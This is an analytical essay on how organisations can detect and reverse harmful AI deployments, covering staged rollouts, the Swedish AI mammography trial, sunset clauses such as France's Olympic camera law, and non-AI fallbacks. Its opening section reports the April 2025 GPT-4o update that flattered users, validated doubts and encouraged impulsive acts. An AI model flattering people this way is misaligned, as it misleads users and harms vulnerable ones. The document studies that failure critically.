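In April 2025 OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, partly because the fault improved the test results. The company had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. OpenAI makes these updates by training the model further with reward signals, which are scores that determine which responses the training favours. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to the model's memory and fresher data.

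OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran a small A/B test, which compares the ratings and usage of people given the new version with those of other users, and the people who tried it seemed to like it. Experienced staff talked with the model, and some of them said it felt slightly off, but they did not flag sycophancy specifically.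 OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

OpenAI decided to launch the update because its metrics were good, even though a few testers were uneasy. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, completed it on Friday, and monitored it for the next two days. By Sunday the problem was clear. Users were widely reporting that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

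OpenAI rolled the update back quickly, but the staging had protected very few people because the update reached everyone before the two days of monitoring began. A larger A/B test would not have helped, because the test measured approval and people tend to approve of a model that flatters them. More users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The only warning before launch came from testers who were judging the model as a whole. The health score had the same weakness as the A/B test, since it did well on the measure its developers had chosen.

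This error was also easy to spot, because anyone could see the model praising a bad idea. A model with a milder form of the error might have stayed in use for months, with the same good ratings and far fewer complaints.

OpenAI then committed to treating behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process, gave hands-on testing more weight, and planned an early test phase for volunteers in some cases. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, which it had not done this time. Institutions that build on a supplier's model, such as clinics, need those announcements so that they can stage the changes themselves.

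Going back was easy partly because the update was only days old. When OpenAI later tried to retire GPT-4o altogether, many users resisted.

### Five years of Swedish mammograms

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, had a much stronger design, but its main result still took almost five years to appear. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on images scored 8 or higher. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading.

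Researchers testing AI-supported breast cancer screening set a safety limit in advance. After 80,000 women had enrolled, they would check whether AI-supported reading was finding more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. They expected standard reading to find about 5. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported that AI-supported reading easily passed this check and reduced the number of readings by 44.3%. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) later found that it had detected 29% more cancers than standard reading across the whole trial.

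More detections do not necessarily mean better screening. The detections included 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the control group, and some of these might never have made the woman ill. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. These tend to be aggressive, and better screening should reduce their number. Counting them means waiting until the next screening is due, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the figures only in January 2026.

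| Published | Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Screen readings, first 80,000 women | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| August 2023 | Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| March 2025 | The same, all women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| January 2026 | Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| January 2026 | Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

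ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduces a press text from *The Lancet*, presents the interval cancer result as a 12% reduction. The actual counts were 82 and 93, and a difference of 11 cases could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse, and they succeeded, though narrowly. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction, they would have needed well over half a million women in each group, about ten times as many as they had. A true increase of similar size would have been just as hard to confirm.

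The trial would also have missed some problems even if it had enrolled more women. The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so they could not have found an error like the one in the health score. The same radiologists read mammograms for both groups, so if working with the software had gradually made them less attentive, their readings for the control group would have become worse too, and comparing the groups would not have revealed the effect.

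### When the model changes before the evidence arrives

The Swedish researchers tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara throughout. Companies that make general-purpose models replace them much more often. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The four did not all replace one another. After the launch, Google's line-up was Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen, without Argon (Willison, 2026). Neon had replaced Argon in the Gemini app (Constantin, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, 2026), so Argon had lasted less than seven weeks there.

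The pace was similar in the summer. Google shipped four of its faster, cheaper Gemini Flash models in 106 days (Fortune, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, 2026). One came out three weeks after the one before it (Axios, *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model*, 2026).

With a replacement every seven weeks, a two-year follow-up like the Swedish one would span about fifteen versions. Any evidence about slow effects would mostly concern models the company had already replaced.

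If evidence of an error arrives only after a model has been replaced, it is more useful when all versions share the cause. For example, if a company trains every model on users' approval, evidence that an old model harmed people by flattering them is a reason to worry about the current one. If only the old model had the error, the evidence comes too late to prevent the harm, but it may still help identify the people who are owed a remedy.

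Researchers can test new versions of some systems on old data. The Swedish team planned to store the trial's mammograms so that it could run newer versions of the software on them and compare the scores with known outcomes. This works because a mammogram stays the same whichever program analyzes it. It would not work well for an AI tutor, because what a pupil writes next depends on what the tutor has just told them.

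Keeping the same hold-back group across versions partly solves the problem. Suppose a school authority keeps some schools off AI tutors for six years, while the others always use the latest model. The authority will learn very little about any particular model, but it will learn how the policy of using the latest one affects pupils. That is arguably more useful, since the authority has to decide whether to continue the policy. Slow harms, such as a weaker ability to work through hard problems alone, would probably build up over several versions anyway.

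But if harm appears, the authority won't know which version caused it, so it will have good grounds for withdrawal but little idea which version to roll back to. The finding may also be out of date, because the six-year comparison would still show harm if the first three models caused it and the current, fourth model had fixed the fault. Pupils in the hold-back schools may also use a chatbot at home. If half of them use one as much as pupils in the other schools do, the measured difference halves and the sample has to be four times as large. Detecting a true shift of 0.01 standard deviations would then take over 600,000 pupils per group.

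Comparing versions can also catch a slow decline across many updates. If the test allows each update to score one point lower than the last on some protected ability, twenty updates can lose twenty points without any of them failing. Lonkar therefore compares each new version with a fixed reference. When the team has to replace the reference, it tests the new one against the old and adds up the losses it has allowed so far. This method quickly detects a gradual decline in the model, but not gradual changes in the people who use it.

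### What staging costs

A staged rollout delays the benefits of a good system. If AI-supported reading had worked as well for the 52,872 women in the Swedish control group as it did for the women in the AI group, screening would have found about 75 more cancers among them. Some of those cancers might have been harmless, but earlier diagnosis could have made treatment easier for other women.

In the two-period model, a small pilot that was sure to reveal any harm was better than full adoption if the exit cost k was above about 1.1. If an organisation always acts on what it finds but recognises harm only with probability q, whether or not it stages the rollout, staging is better only if qk is above about 1.1. This threshold is the same whatever share of users starts first, because the benefit the organisation gives up and the exit cost it may avoid are both proportional to the share still waiting.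 If k is 2, q must be above about 56%. If k is 1, adopting at once is better even if the organisation is certain to recognise harm. The case for staging is stronger when staging raises q, as it can when the organisation assigns the first users at random and measures the right things.

Staged rollouts also give people unequal access, and those who get the worse service have reason to object. Unequal access is easiest to defend while nobody knows which service is worse and people are assigned at random. Patients may object less than one would expect. Of the first 80,160 women who came for screening during the Swedish trial, only 127 opted out.

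A staged rollout becomes harder to defend once early results look good. In Sweden, the workload figures came out almost two and a half years before the interval cancer figures. Lång explains in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that many Swedish regions had already started to use AI in screening by the time the final results appeared. Those results were reassuring, so these regions probably chose well. But if every region had switched in 2023 and a harm took five years to emerge, Sweden would have had no women still being screened without AI to use as a comparison group.

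Measurement also costs money. If assessing one person costs $20 a year, following two groups of 160,000 people each costs $6.4 million a year. A local benefits office could not pay for that, but a company with 500 million weekly users could, and a hold-back group of 80,000 would include fewer than one in 6,000 of its users. Large suppliers and national health services are therefore better placed than most customers to run long comparisons, although a supplier has less reason to publish a bad result.

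## Sunset clauses and compulsory renewal

A staged rollout can show that a system is harmful, but someone still has to remove it. Under an open-ended permission, the system runs until a manager, minister or legislature finds time to stop it, and whoever tries must usually prove the harm first. A sunset clause ends the permission unless the people who want to keep the system make the case for renewal in time, so inaction leads to removal.

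In the formula, a sunset clause raises r, the chance that a recognised error leads to action. It raises q, the chance of recognising the error, only if it also requires an evaluation. Without one, officials may reach the expiry date knowing little more than they did at launch.

A sunset clause does not reduce k, the exit cost. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) describes two imaginary hospitals that cannot correct their AI systems. In the first, an oversight committee can order a suspension, but the hospital cannot safely operate without the system. In the second, switching to a different system would be easy, but nobody has a duty to consider evidence against the present one. A sunset clause would help only the second hospital.

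The clause can also remove good systems by accident, when a busy legislature misses the date. In the running example with k = 1, suppose a clause raises r from 0.4 to 0.9. If the organisation is sure to notice harm, this adds 0.18 to the value of adopting. Losing a harmless system by accident costs 1.44 times the probability of such a lapse, so the clause is worth having if that probability is below about one in eight. If q is only 0.1, it must be below about one in eighty. (Both figures ignore the harmful systems that an accidental lapse would also remove.)

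### What expires

The effect of an expiry date depends on what it applies to.

| What expires | If nobody acts | Kind of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| A law permitting a type of system | Every user must stop, whoever the supplier is | Withdrawal everywhere |
| A contract | One customer loses one supplier's system | Usually supplier replacement |
| An operating authorisation | One site or organisation must stop | Local withdrawal |
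| A model version | The supplier switches off the old version | Usually none, since customers move to its successor |

The first row holds only if using the system without permission is illegal. A contract's expiry is a weaker check on a value error because the customer can renew the contract or buy a system with the same fault from a competitor.

Unlike a sunset clause, the retirement of a model version can extend the use of AI by default. Suppliers of general-purpose models announce dates when old versions will stop working, and a customer who does nothing often ends up on the newer one. After that date, no customer can roll back to the old version. A hospital with two years of results on one version may lose that version just as the results become informative. The hospital could ask in its contract for the old version to stay available for a year after its replacement. It could also treat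 each retirement as an expiry date and bar staff from using the successor until someone has approved it.

### Catching a five-year error with a two-year clause

Suppose a job centre uses software to recommend courses to unemployed people. The supplier trained it to get people into work quickly, so it favours short courses. Five years later, those people earn less than they would have after longer training.

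The centre has permission to use the software for two years from January 2027. At the renewals in January 2029 and January 2031, nobody is five years past their course, so even an excellent evaluation will not find the harm. By the third renewal, in January 2033, the people who took courses in 2027 have passed five years, and reviewers can see the harm if they look at them. But if each review covers only the people who have joined since the last renewal, no review will follow anyone for more than two years, and the centre could keep renewing the software for thirty years without finding the error.

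Short permissions are usually better than a single six-year one if every review looks back at all the evidence since the first day. A six-year permission would also last long enough to reveal the problem, but nobody knows in advance how long a problem will take to detect. Six years without a decision point would let errors that could be detected sooner continue, and would give the centre longer to become dependent.

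The centre must therefore collect data for the review from the start. Reviewers in 2033 will need to know what the software recommended to each person in 2027, what that person earned afterwards, and what happened to similar people guided by human advisers. They cannot create a comparison group six years later if nobody kept one.

Someone other than the supplier or the centre's managers should do the evaluation and finish it early enough for people to act on it. The clause should also state what happens if the results are inconclusive. If inconclusive results are enough for renewal, the burden of proof moves back to the critics. The centre also needs a workable alternative on the expiry date, or it will renew regardless of what the evaluators find.

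A limit on renewals stops a temporary permission from becoming permanent. But the limit must also allow for the lag. If the rules allow only one renewal, permission ends in January 2031, a year before anyone reaches the five-year mark. The centre would then stop using a harmful system without learning that it was harmful, and might buy a similar one later.

### The record of temporary laws

Legislatures have used expiry dates for centuries, so there is much more experience with temporary laws in general than with temporary permission for AI. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), an influential defence of such laws, the American legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that legislatures should usually respond to newly recognised risks with temporary laws, because they can then decide again when they know more. The reasoning is close to Arrow and Fisher's argument about the forest.

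In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás distinguished sunset clauses, which end a law on a certain date, from experimental laws. An experimental law tries out a rule for a limited time, often on a limited group, so that legislators can evaluate it. A law that has an end date but isn't much of an experiment probably raises r but not q.

In 1976 Colorado became the first US state to pass a general sunset law, which closed state agencies unless legislators renewed them. Most other states followed within a few years, but several later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Texas kept its system and reviews most agencies about every twelve years. It has abolished a few dozen, but most survive, usually with changes that legislators write into the renewal. In 2017 Texas legislators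 failed to renew the state's medical board in their regular session, after the renewal was used as leverage in an unrelated dispute, and the governor had to call a special session to keep the board open.

Expiry dates in US surveillance law did little to reveal the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, but they seem to have helped people act once they knew about it. In 2001 Congress gave sixteen provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act an end date of December 2005, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. It repeatedly renewed section 215, which the National Security Agency was secretly using to collect the phone records. The public learned of this from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, not from the renewals. When the section next came up for renewal, in 2015, opponents had both evidence and a deadline, and Congress ended the bulk collection. It let the section's expanded powers lapse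 in 2020.

### France's Olympic cameras

France has run the clearest test so far of a sunset clause for AI. A law of May 2023 allowed police and transport operators to run software on images from security cameras and drones before, during and after the 2024 Paris Olympics. The software could alert staff in real time to eight kinds of event, including abandoned objects, weapons, fires, dangerous crowding and people entering a forbidden area.

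The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC* (2023), in which France's constitutional court upheld this part of the law, describes two levels of expiry. The whole trial would end on 31 March 2025, and each use within it needed an authorisation of at most one month from a prefect, the state's local representative. A prefect could renew an authorisation only if the original conditions still applied. Under the law, a prefect "may" end an authorisation when those conditions no longer applied, but the court ruled that the prefect must do so immediately. The law also banned facial recognition and any automated link to other personal data.

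The court added that Parliament would have to draw on the evaluation, including evidence of how well the system prevented disorder, before making the system permanent. It did not require this for another temporary extension.

The government had to give Parliament an evaluation by the end of 2024. The evaluation committee delivered its report on 24 January 2025, 66 days before the trial expired. According to *Rapport d'information*, by senators Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), the interior minister appointed the committee's chair, who had to be independent. Half of the members were parliamentarians, a mayor and outside experts, and the other half mostly represented the services that used or might use the software. The senators praised the quality of the committee's work but recommended that the law guarantee its independence in future.

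In the trial, the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes used the software 47 times, at about 30 events and with about 800 cameras, for a total cost of around €0.9 million. It detected intrusions, movement in the wrong direction and overcrowding fairly well. Results for abandoned objects and weapons were uneven, and those for fires and people who had fallen were very poor. The alerts led the Paris police to intervene once and the SNCF seven times. Dumont and de La Gontrie point out that an alert can also be valuable without an intervention, by helping an operator decide that nothing is wrong.

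The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) called the operational benefit "limited but real" and found that the system, as it stood, did not infringe civil liberties. The committee had trouble measuring how many incidents the software missed, and it did not study other technical solutions. Nearly all its evidence concerned one company's product. The Olympics were also an unusual test, because with so many police on the streets, the software had less to add.

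The trial was much too short to reveal an error that surfaces slowly. The software ran for 29 days during the Games and seldom for more than two or three days at other events. If constant analysis gradually made people avoid public gatherings, or led police to neglect risks that the software could not detect, nobody could have seen either effect in these data.

Dumont and de La Gontrie concluded that the results were too limited to justify making the system permanent or abandoning it, and recommended extending the trial. All four users had asked to keep the software, or at least to continue testing it. The recommendation is reasonable after a short test, but it reverses the burden of proof, because under a strict sunset clause a system should lapse unless its supporters have shown that it works.

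### From 2025 to 2030

Parliament tried to extend the trial through an amendment to a transport security bill. In April 2025 the constitutional court struck out the amendment because it was not even indirectly linked to the original bill, according to a later submission to the court by La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital rights group that opposes the technology. An Assemblée nationale paper on cameras in shops confirms that the trial had already ended on 31 March. The sunset clause therefore led to a withdrawal, but because a rule about amendments blocked the extension, not because of anything in the evaluation.

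Parliament later revived the trial, to run until the end of 2027, in a law for the 2030 Winter Olympics. In the Assemblée nationale's law committee in December 2025, a member argued that the first trial had been too short and should be given more time. The member also defended an end date before the 2030 Games, arguing that an experiment should not go on for ever.

Within months, the government proposed to extend it again, to 31 December 2030, in a wide-ranging security bill known as RIPOST. Green members, including Amirshahi and Arrighi, wanted to keep the 2027 date, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the technology worked. The right-wing UDR group called the technology operationally useful in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, though both sides could find support in the same evaluation.

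Parliament adopted the law in July 2026, and the constitutional court upheld most of it on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) sets out the new terms. The trial runs until 2030. It covers events, as well as the surroundings of buildings and public places particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. An authorisation can last three months instead of one, and prefects can renew it for as long as the threat persists. La Quadrature du Net expects some sites to have the software almost permanently. In September 2026 it was still unclear whether the evaluation committee would continue.

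The timing of the next evaluation is also a concern. The government's amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, changed 2027 to 2030 in the paragraph that had ordered the first evaluation. If that paragraph still sets the deadline, the law may not require another report to Parliament until the permission is about to expire.

The longer trial could still be useful. A little over four years of data from fixed sites, which the RIPOST law was the first to allow, would be far better evidence of slow effects than a month of Olympic data, provided that someone collects them and compares the sites with similar places that lack the software. But the trial has expanded before its supporters have shown that the original version worked. The Conseil d'État, which advises the French government on legislation, warned in its opinion on the RIPOST bill, *Avis sur un projet de loi renforçant la sécurité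 du quotidien* (2026), that governments tend to justify restrictions on liberty by exceptional circumstances and later make them permanent or extend them step by step.

The French experience also shows that expiry depends on enforcement. The data protection regulator, CNIL, found that existing law did not allow the use of a video algorithm to watch school entrances, and the finding came before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Shops are harder to police, and La Quadrature du Net reports that they continue to install theft-detection software on a large scale, even though both CNIL and the Conseil d'État have found it illegal. In February 2026 the lower house voted for the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l'utilisation par les commerçants d'outils d'analyse* (2026), which would legalise such software as another experiment, ending on 31 December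 2027. The bill has since stalled, and Parliament kept its contents out of the RIPOST law.

### Rules that make public bodies stop

A rule can also end permission to use a system that fails to meet a condition, whatever the date. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum, M-25-21, on federal agencies' use of AI. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum safeguards for these systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

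The rule raises r because an official has to obtain and justify an exception to keep a non-compliant system. It may also raise q through testing and monitoring, but only if the agency tests for the right thing. An agency could thoroughly test a program like the health score, find that it predicts cost very well, and keep it.

Early evidence of compliance is mixed. A March 2024 memorandum from the previous administration required agencies to stop non-compliant uses by 1 December 2024 but allowed them to request extensions of up to a year. Several did, including the Department of Homeland Security. The 2025 memorandum replaced it and moved the general deadline to April 2026, sixteen months later than the original. Agencies therefore had good reason to expect that a stop-use date might move.

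Counting the systems that agencies switch off would not show whether the rule works either. Tran notes that an organisation may cancel a system because of a budget cut or a price rise. Better evidence would show that a particular concern reached an official with the power to act on it and led to a change in practice.

### Objections and replies

Critics of sunset clauses say that renewal becomes routine, and the French and American records provide plenty of evidence for this. But a high renewal rate does not prove that a clause has failed. If one system in five is harmful and the organisation catches every one, it should still renew 80% of them. If it catches only one harmful system in ten, it will renew 98%. What happens at each renewal matters more. Tran accepts that keeping a system after a review can be a sound decision, as long as the institution documents its reasons and can still reverse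 it. Legislators used renewal to impose changes in Texas and in the 2015 surveillance debate, but in France they mostly used it to widen the permission.

Every expiry date also invites lobbying. The US tax credit for research began as a temporary measure in 1981, and Congress extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Companies that benefited had a reason to lobby before each deadline. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that temporary tax provisions encourage this lobbying and can give politicians a regular source of campaign donations. AI suppliers would have the same incentive, while people whom a system harms slightly might not know that a vote was due. Longer permissions would mean fewer occasions for lobbying, and an independent evaluation would give legislators something other than the supplier's figures, but neither would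 remove the suppliers' advantage.

Uncertainty may also deter investment. If adapting software to a city's cameras costs three times what it earns in a year, no supplier will do it for a two-year permission. The French trial had a similar problem, since calibrating the cameras took time and most events ended within days. Governments can set a period long enough for suppliers to recover reasonable costs, or pay for the setup themselves. Ranchordás also points out that a permanent law offers less certainty than it seems to, because a legislature can repeal it at any time, whereas everyone can plan for a published date. Losing some of this investment is still harmful, but losing the rest may be a benefit, since an investment that pays off only after ten years of uninterrupted use is also likely to make the system harder to leave.

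The last objection is that safeguards can expire along with powers. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and in 2004 let the ban lapse. In France, the temporary article that permitted the software also contained the ban on facial recognition. Letting both expire is safe only if using the software without express permission is clearly illegal, and before 2023 the law was uncertain enough that transport operators and towns used the software without it. Legislators can avoid the problem by putting the prohibition and its safeguards in permanent law and giving only the exception an end date.

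## Keeping a working non-AI fallback

An organisation can retire a system on its expiry date only if it can do the work some other way. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how an organisation can keep the legal authority to stop a system and physical access to it, but still find stopping very hard because it has no workable alternative.

A non-AI fallback lowers the exit cost k by giving the organisation an alternative to the AI system. It can also raise q, the chance of recognising harm in time, because the organisation can compare the system's decisions with those people make unaided.

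### What makes a fallback real

An AI system needs a working fallback as well as an off-switch. CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, recommends letting operators turn off an AI component whenever they need to, and warns that performance will then depend heavily on the non-AI parts. One of its examples is an autonomous minibus, from the Chinese company Baidu, that carries a staff member who can take over by braking. The staff member is the fallback, since the switch would be useless without someone in the seat who can drive.

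In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) writes of banks and other regulated firms that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Firms often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby accepts this only if the firm staffs the human fallback, the staff can still work without the AI, and they do so often enough to keep the skill. In one invented example, a bank runs a chatbot alongside a call centre large enough to take every query. The bank can manage a chatbot failure, but the greater risk is that it will gradually shrink the call centre until the centre can no longer take the load. Shelby argues from regulation and invented examples, and does not measure how often real fallbacks fail.

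For an office that decides benefit claims, a working fallback has five parts, starting with a trigger. A system with a value error keeps answering on time, so the error is harder to notice than an outage. Shelby describes a lender whose credit model becomes steadily less accurate as the lender moves into a new group of customers, while every availability monitor shows normal service. The trigger therefore has to depend on whether decisions are right, and the office has to set it in advance. It might switch to manual work if claimants win more than 15% of appeals for three months running, or if a yearly review finds that people with a particular illness are giving up their claims.

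The office also needs a named person, and a deputy, who can order the switch to the non-AI fallback without asking the supplier or a manager whose targets depend on the AI system.

The fallback also needs staff who still decide cases themselves, because approving an AI system's drafts is a different job. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a real product would get wrong, so the results don't measure how much harm such advice does in a clinic. But they are good evidence that people who see the AI's answer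 first are not exercising the judgement they would need without it.

Staff also need records they can use without the AI. If an office has spent three years keeping the AI's summaries but not the claimants' letters, caseworkers who suspect the AI is wrong will have only its own output to work from. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records where the AI can't access them, and test whether they can restore them.

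Finally, the office has to rehearse at realistic volume, because a short test with a few easy claims shows little about whether staff could handle a normal workload. It should turn the system off for several days in a normal week and use whoever is on shift, including people who joined after the office adopted the AI. It should record how long staff take to reach a steady pace, how many mistakes they make and how many claims pile up. The rehearsal should also include difficult claims. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research which found that airline pilots who rely on cockpit automation keep the physical skill of flying by hand better than the thinking that goes with it. The paper also notes that earlier work hasn't settled how much capacity an organisation needs when an automated check fails, how long that capacity lasts or how long it takes to rebuild.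 Until someone answers those questions, an organisation's own rehearsals are probably its best evidence.

Keeping a working non-AI fallback would be a waste of effort for software that drafts the staff newsletter. Shelby reserves extensive precautions for systems critical to an important service, and recommends only ordinary monitoring where a failure matters little and a replacement is easy to find.

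The manual cases can also work as a hold-back group, provided that the office picks them at random. Suppose it decides 1,000 claims a day, 100 of them by hand, on 250 working days a year. After a year it can compare 25,000 manual decisions with 225,000 by the AI, and has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of

2.8 × √(1/25,000 + 1/225,000) ≈ 0.019 standard deviations.

That is a sensitive test for a single office. It fails if staff can see the AI's answer, or if managers send them only the awkward claims, as managers naturally would. As with any hold-back group, someone also has to follow the claimants for long enough.

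### A model of how skills fade

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a mathematical model of what happens to people's abilities when they hand work to an AI. It has three main quantities, each between 0 and 1. H is human ability, D is the share of tasks that people delegate, and K is the ability of the AI. Human ability changes over time according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

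The first part describes learning, at a rate set by α. People learn only from the tasks they still do, which is why the term contains 1 − D. They learn faster if they already have some skill to build on, and more slowly as they approach mastery. The small constant ε, set at 0.01, allows a complete beginner to learn a little. The second part describes forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. Delegation changes according to

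dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD̄],

where D̄ is the average delegation among colleagues. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and when everyone around them is doing so. This creates a loop, because delegating erodes a person's skill, which widens the gap between the person and the AI, which is a reason to delegate more.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 workers over 200 time steps. The workers began with an ability of about 0.8 and delegated about a tenth of their work, and the AI was unavailable 5% of the time. With K below 0.80, average ability stayed above 0.80. It ended at 0.59 with K at 0.85, at 0.16 with K at 0.90, and at 0.05 with K at 0.95. The fall is steepest at a K of about 0.85, which Park and colleagues call the critical threshold. An AI slightly better than one that does no harm to people's skills can therefore destroy most of them. (The name comes from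 ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.)

They then set K at 0.90 and required workers to do a fixed share of tasks without the AI.

| Share of tasks done without AI | Final human ability |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The simulation's headline result is that requiring 20% practice, or one day a week, preserves 92% more ability than no requirement. But it still leaves workers with an ability of 0.305, which is less than two-fifths of what they started with and below the 0.5 that Park and colleagues set as the threshold for resilience. Only the 40% requirement clears that threshold, so the results support requiring two days a week.

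These results come from a model, and nobody has observed such a collapse. Park and colleagues fitted the rates of learning and forgetting to 15-year-olds' mathematics scores on the OECD's PISA tests in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using each country's internet adoption to stand in for delegation. With three parameters, the model accounts for about 95% of the variation in 102 scores, but going online is not the same as delegating work to an AI, and schools changed in many other ways over those years. They also matched the forgetting rate to four studies of particular skills: exams after using GPT-4, colonoscopy, navigation after using GPS, and flying. Each match used a single drop in performance, and one adjustable rate can reproduce any single drop, so these matches do not test the model. Park and colleagues call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis". Its position probably also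 depends partly on the starting ability of 0.8, since an AI below that level is no better than the average worker on the first day.

Their claim that the loss is practically irreversible is weaker still. They write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, and their supplement estimates 2,000 time steps to get from no ability to 0.5 after people stop using the AI. Their own equation gives a much shorter time. With D = 0 and their values of α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, it takes

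ln(102) / (0.05 × 1.01) ≈ 92 steps.

The figure of 2,000 is 1/(αε), which assumes that people keep learning as slowly as on the first day. Starting from an ability of 0.159, reaching 0.5 takes about 32 steps, in a simulation that ran for 200. So even if the model is right about how skills fade, it implies a slow and expensive recovery, which raises k but does not make withdrawal impossible.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

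The most direct evidence on how professionals perform without AI after getting used to it comes from colonoscopy. Doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the usual measure of quality is the share of examinations that find at least one. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

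The review calls this an early signal, which seems right. The study did not assign patients or doctors at random, so the patients examined without the software may have been different after its arrival, or the season may have affected the results. The study also covered only three months before and three months after the software arrived, so it cannot show whether the effect lasts.

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they had it, and after it was removed (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They counted the colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

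| Phase | Seven less experienced doctors | Six experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| With the software | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| After its removal | 36.3% | 27.2% |

The software clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly worse afterwards than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for their other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary.

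That would fit both sets of results, but the Norwegian trial does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14. All the doctors had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, so it provides no evidence about people who learn the job with AI from their first day. In a few years, those people will be most of the staff in many offices. A temporary loss would matter too, because doctors or caseworkers would perform worse in the first weeks after the AI is switched off, when the fallback has the most work to do.

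An organisation can lose more than individual skill. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed systems leave behind, argues that removing an AI does not bring back the experienced staff who left, their unwritten knowledge or their confidence in their own decisions. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) adds that a firm can reduce its workforce and see no drop in output until something breaks. Output figures therefore can't show whether a fallback still exists.

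### The price of keeping people in practice

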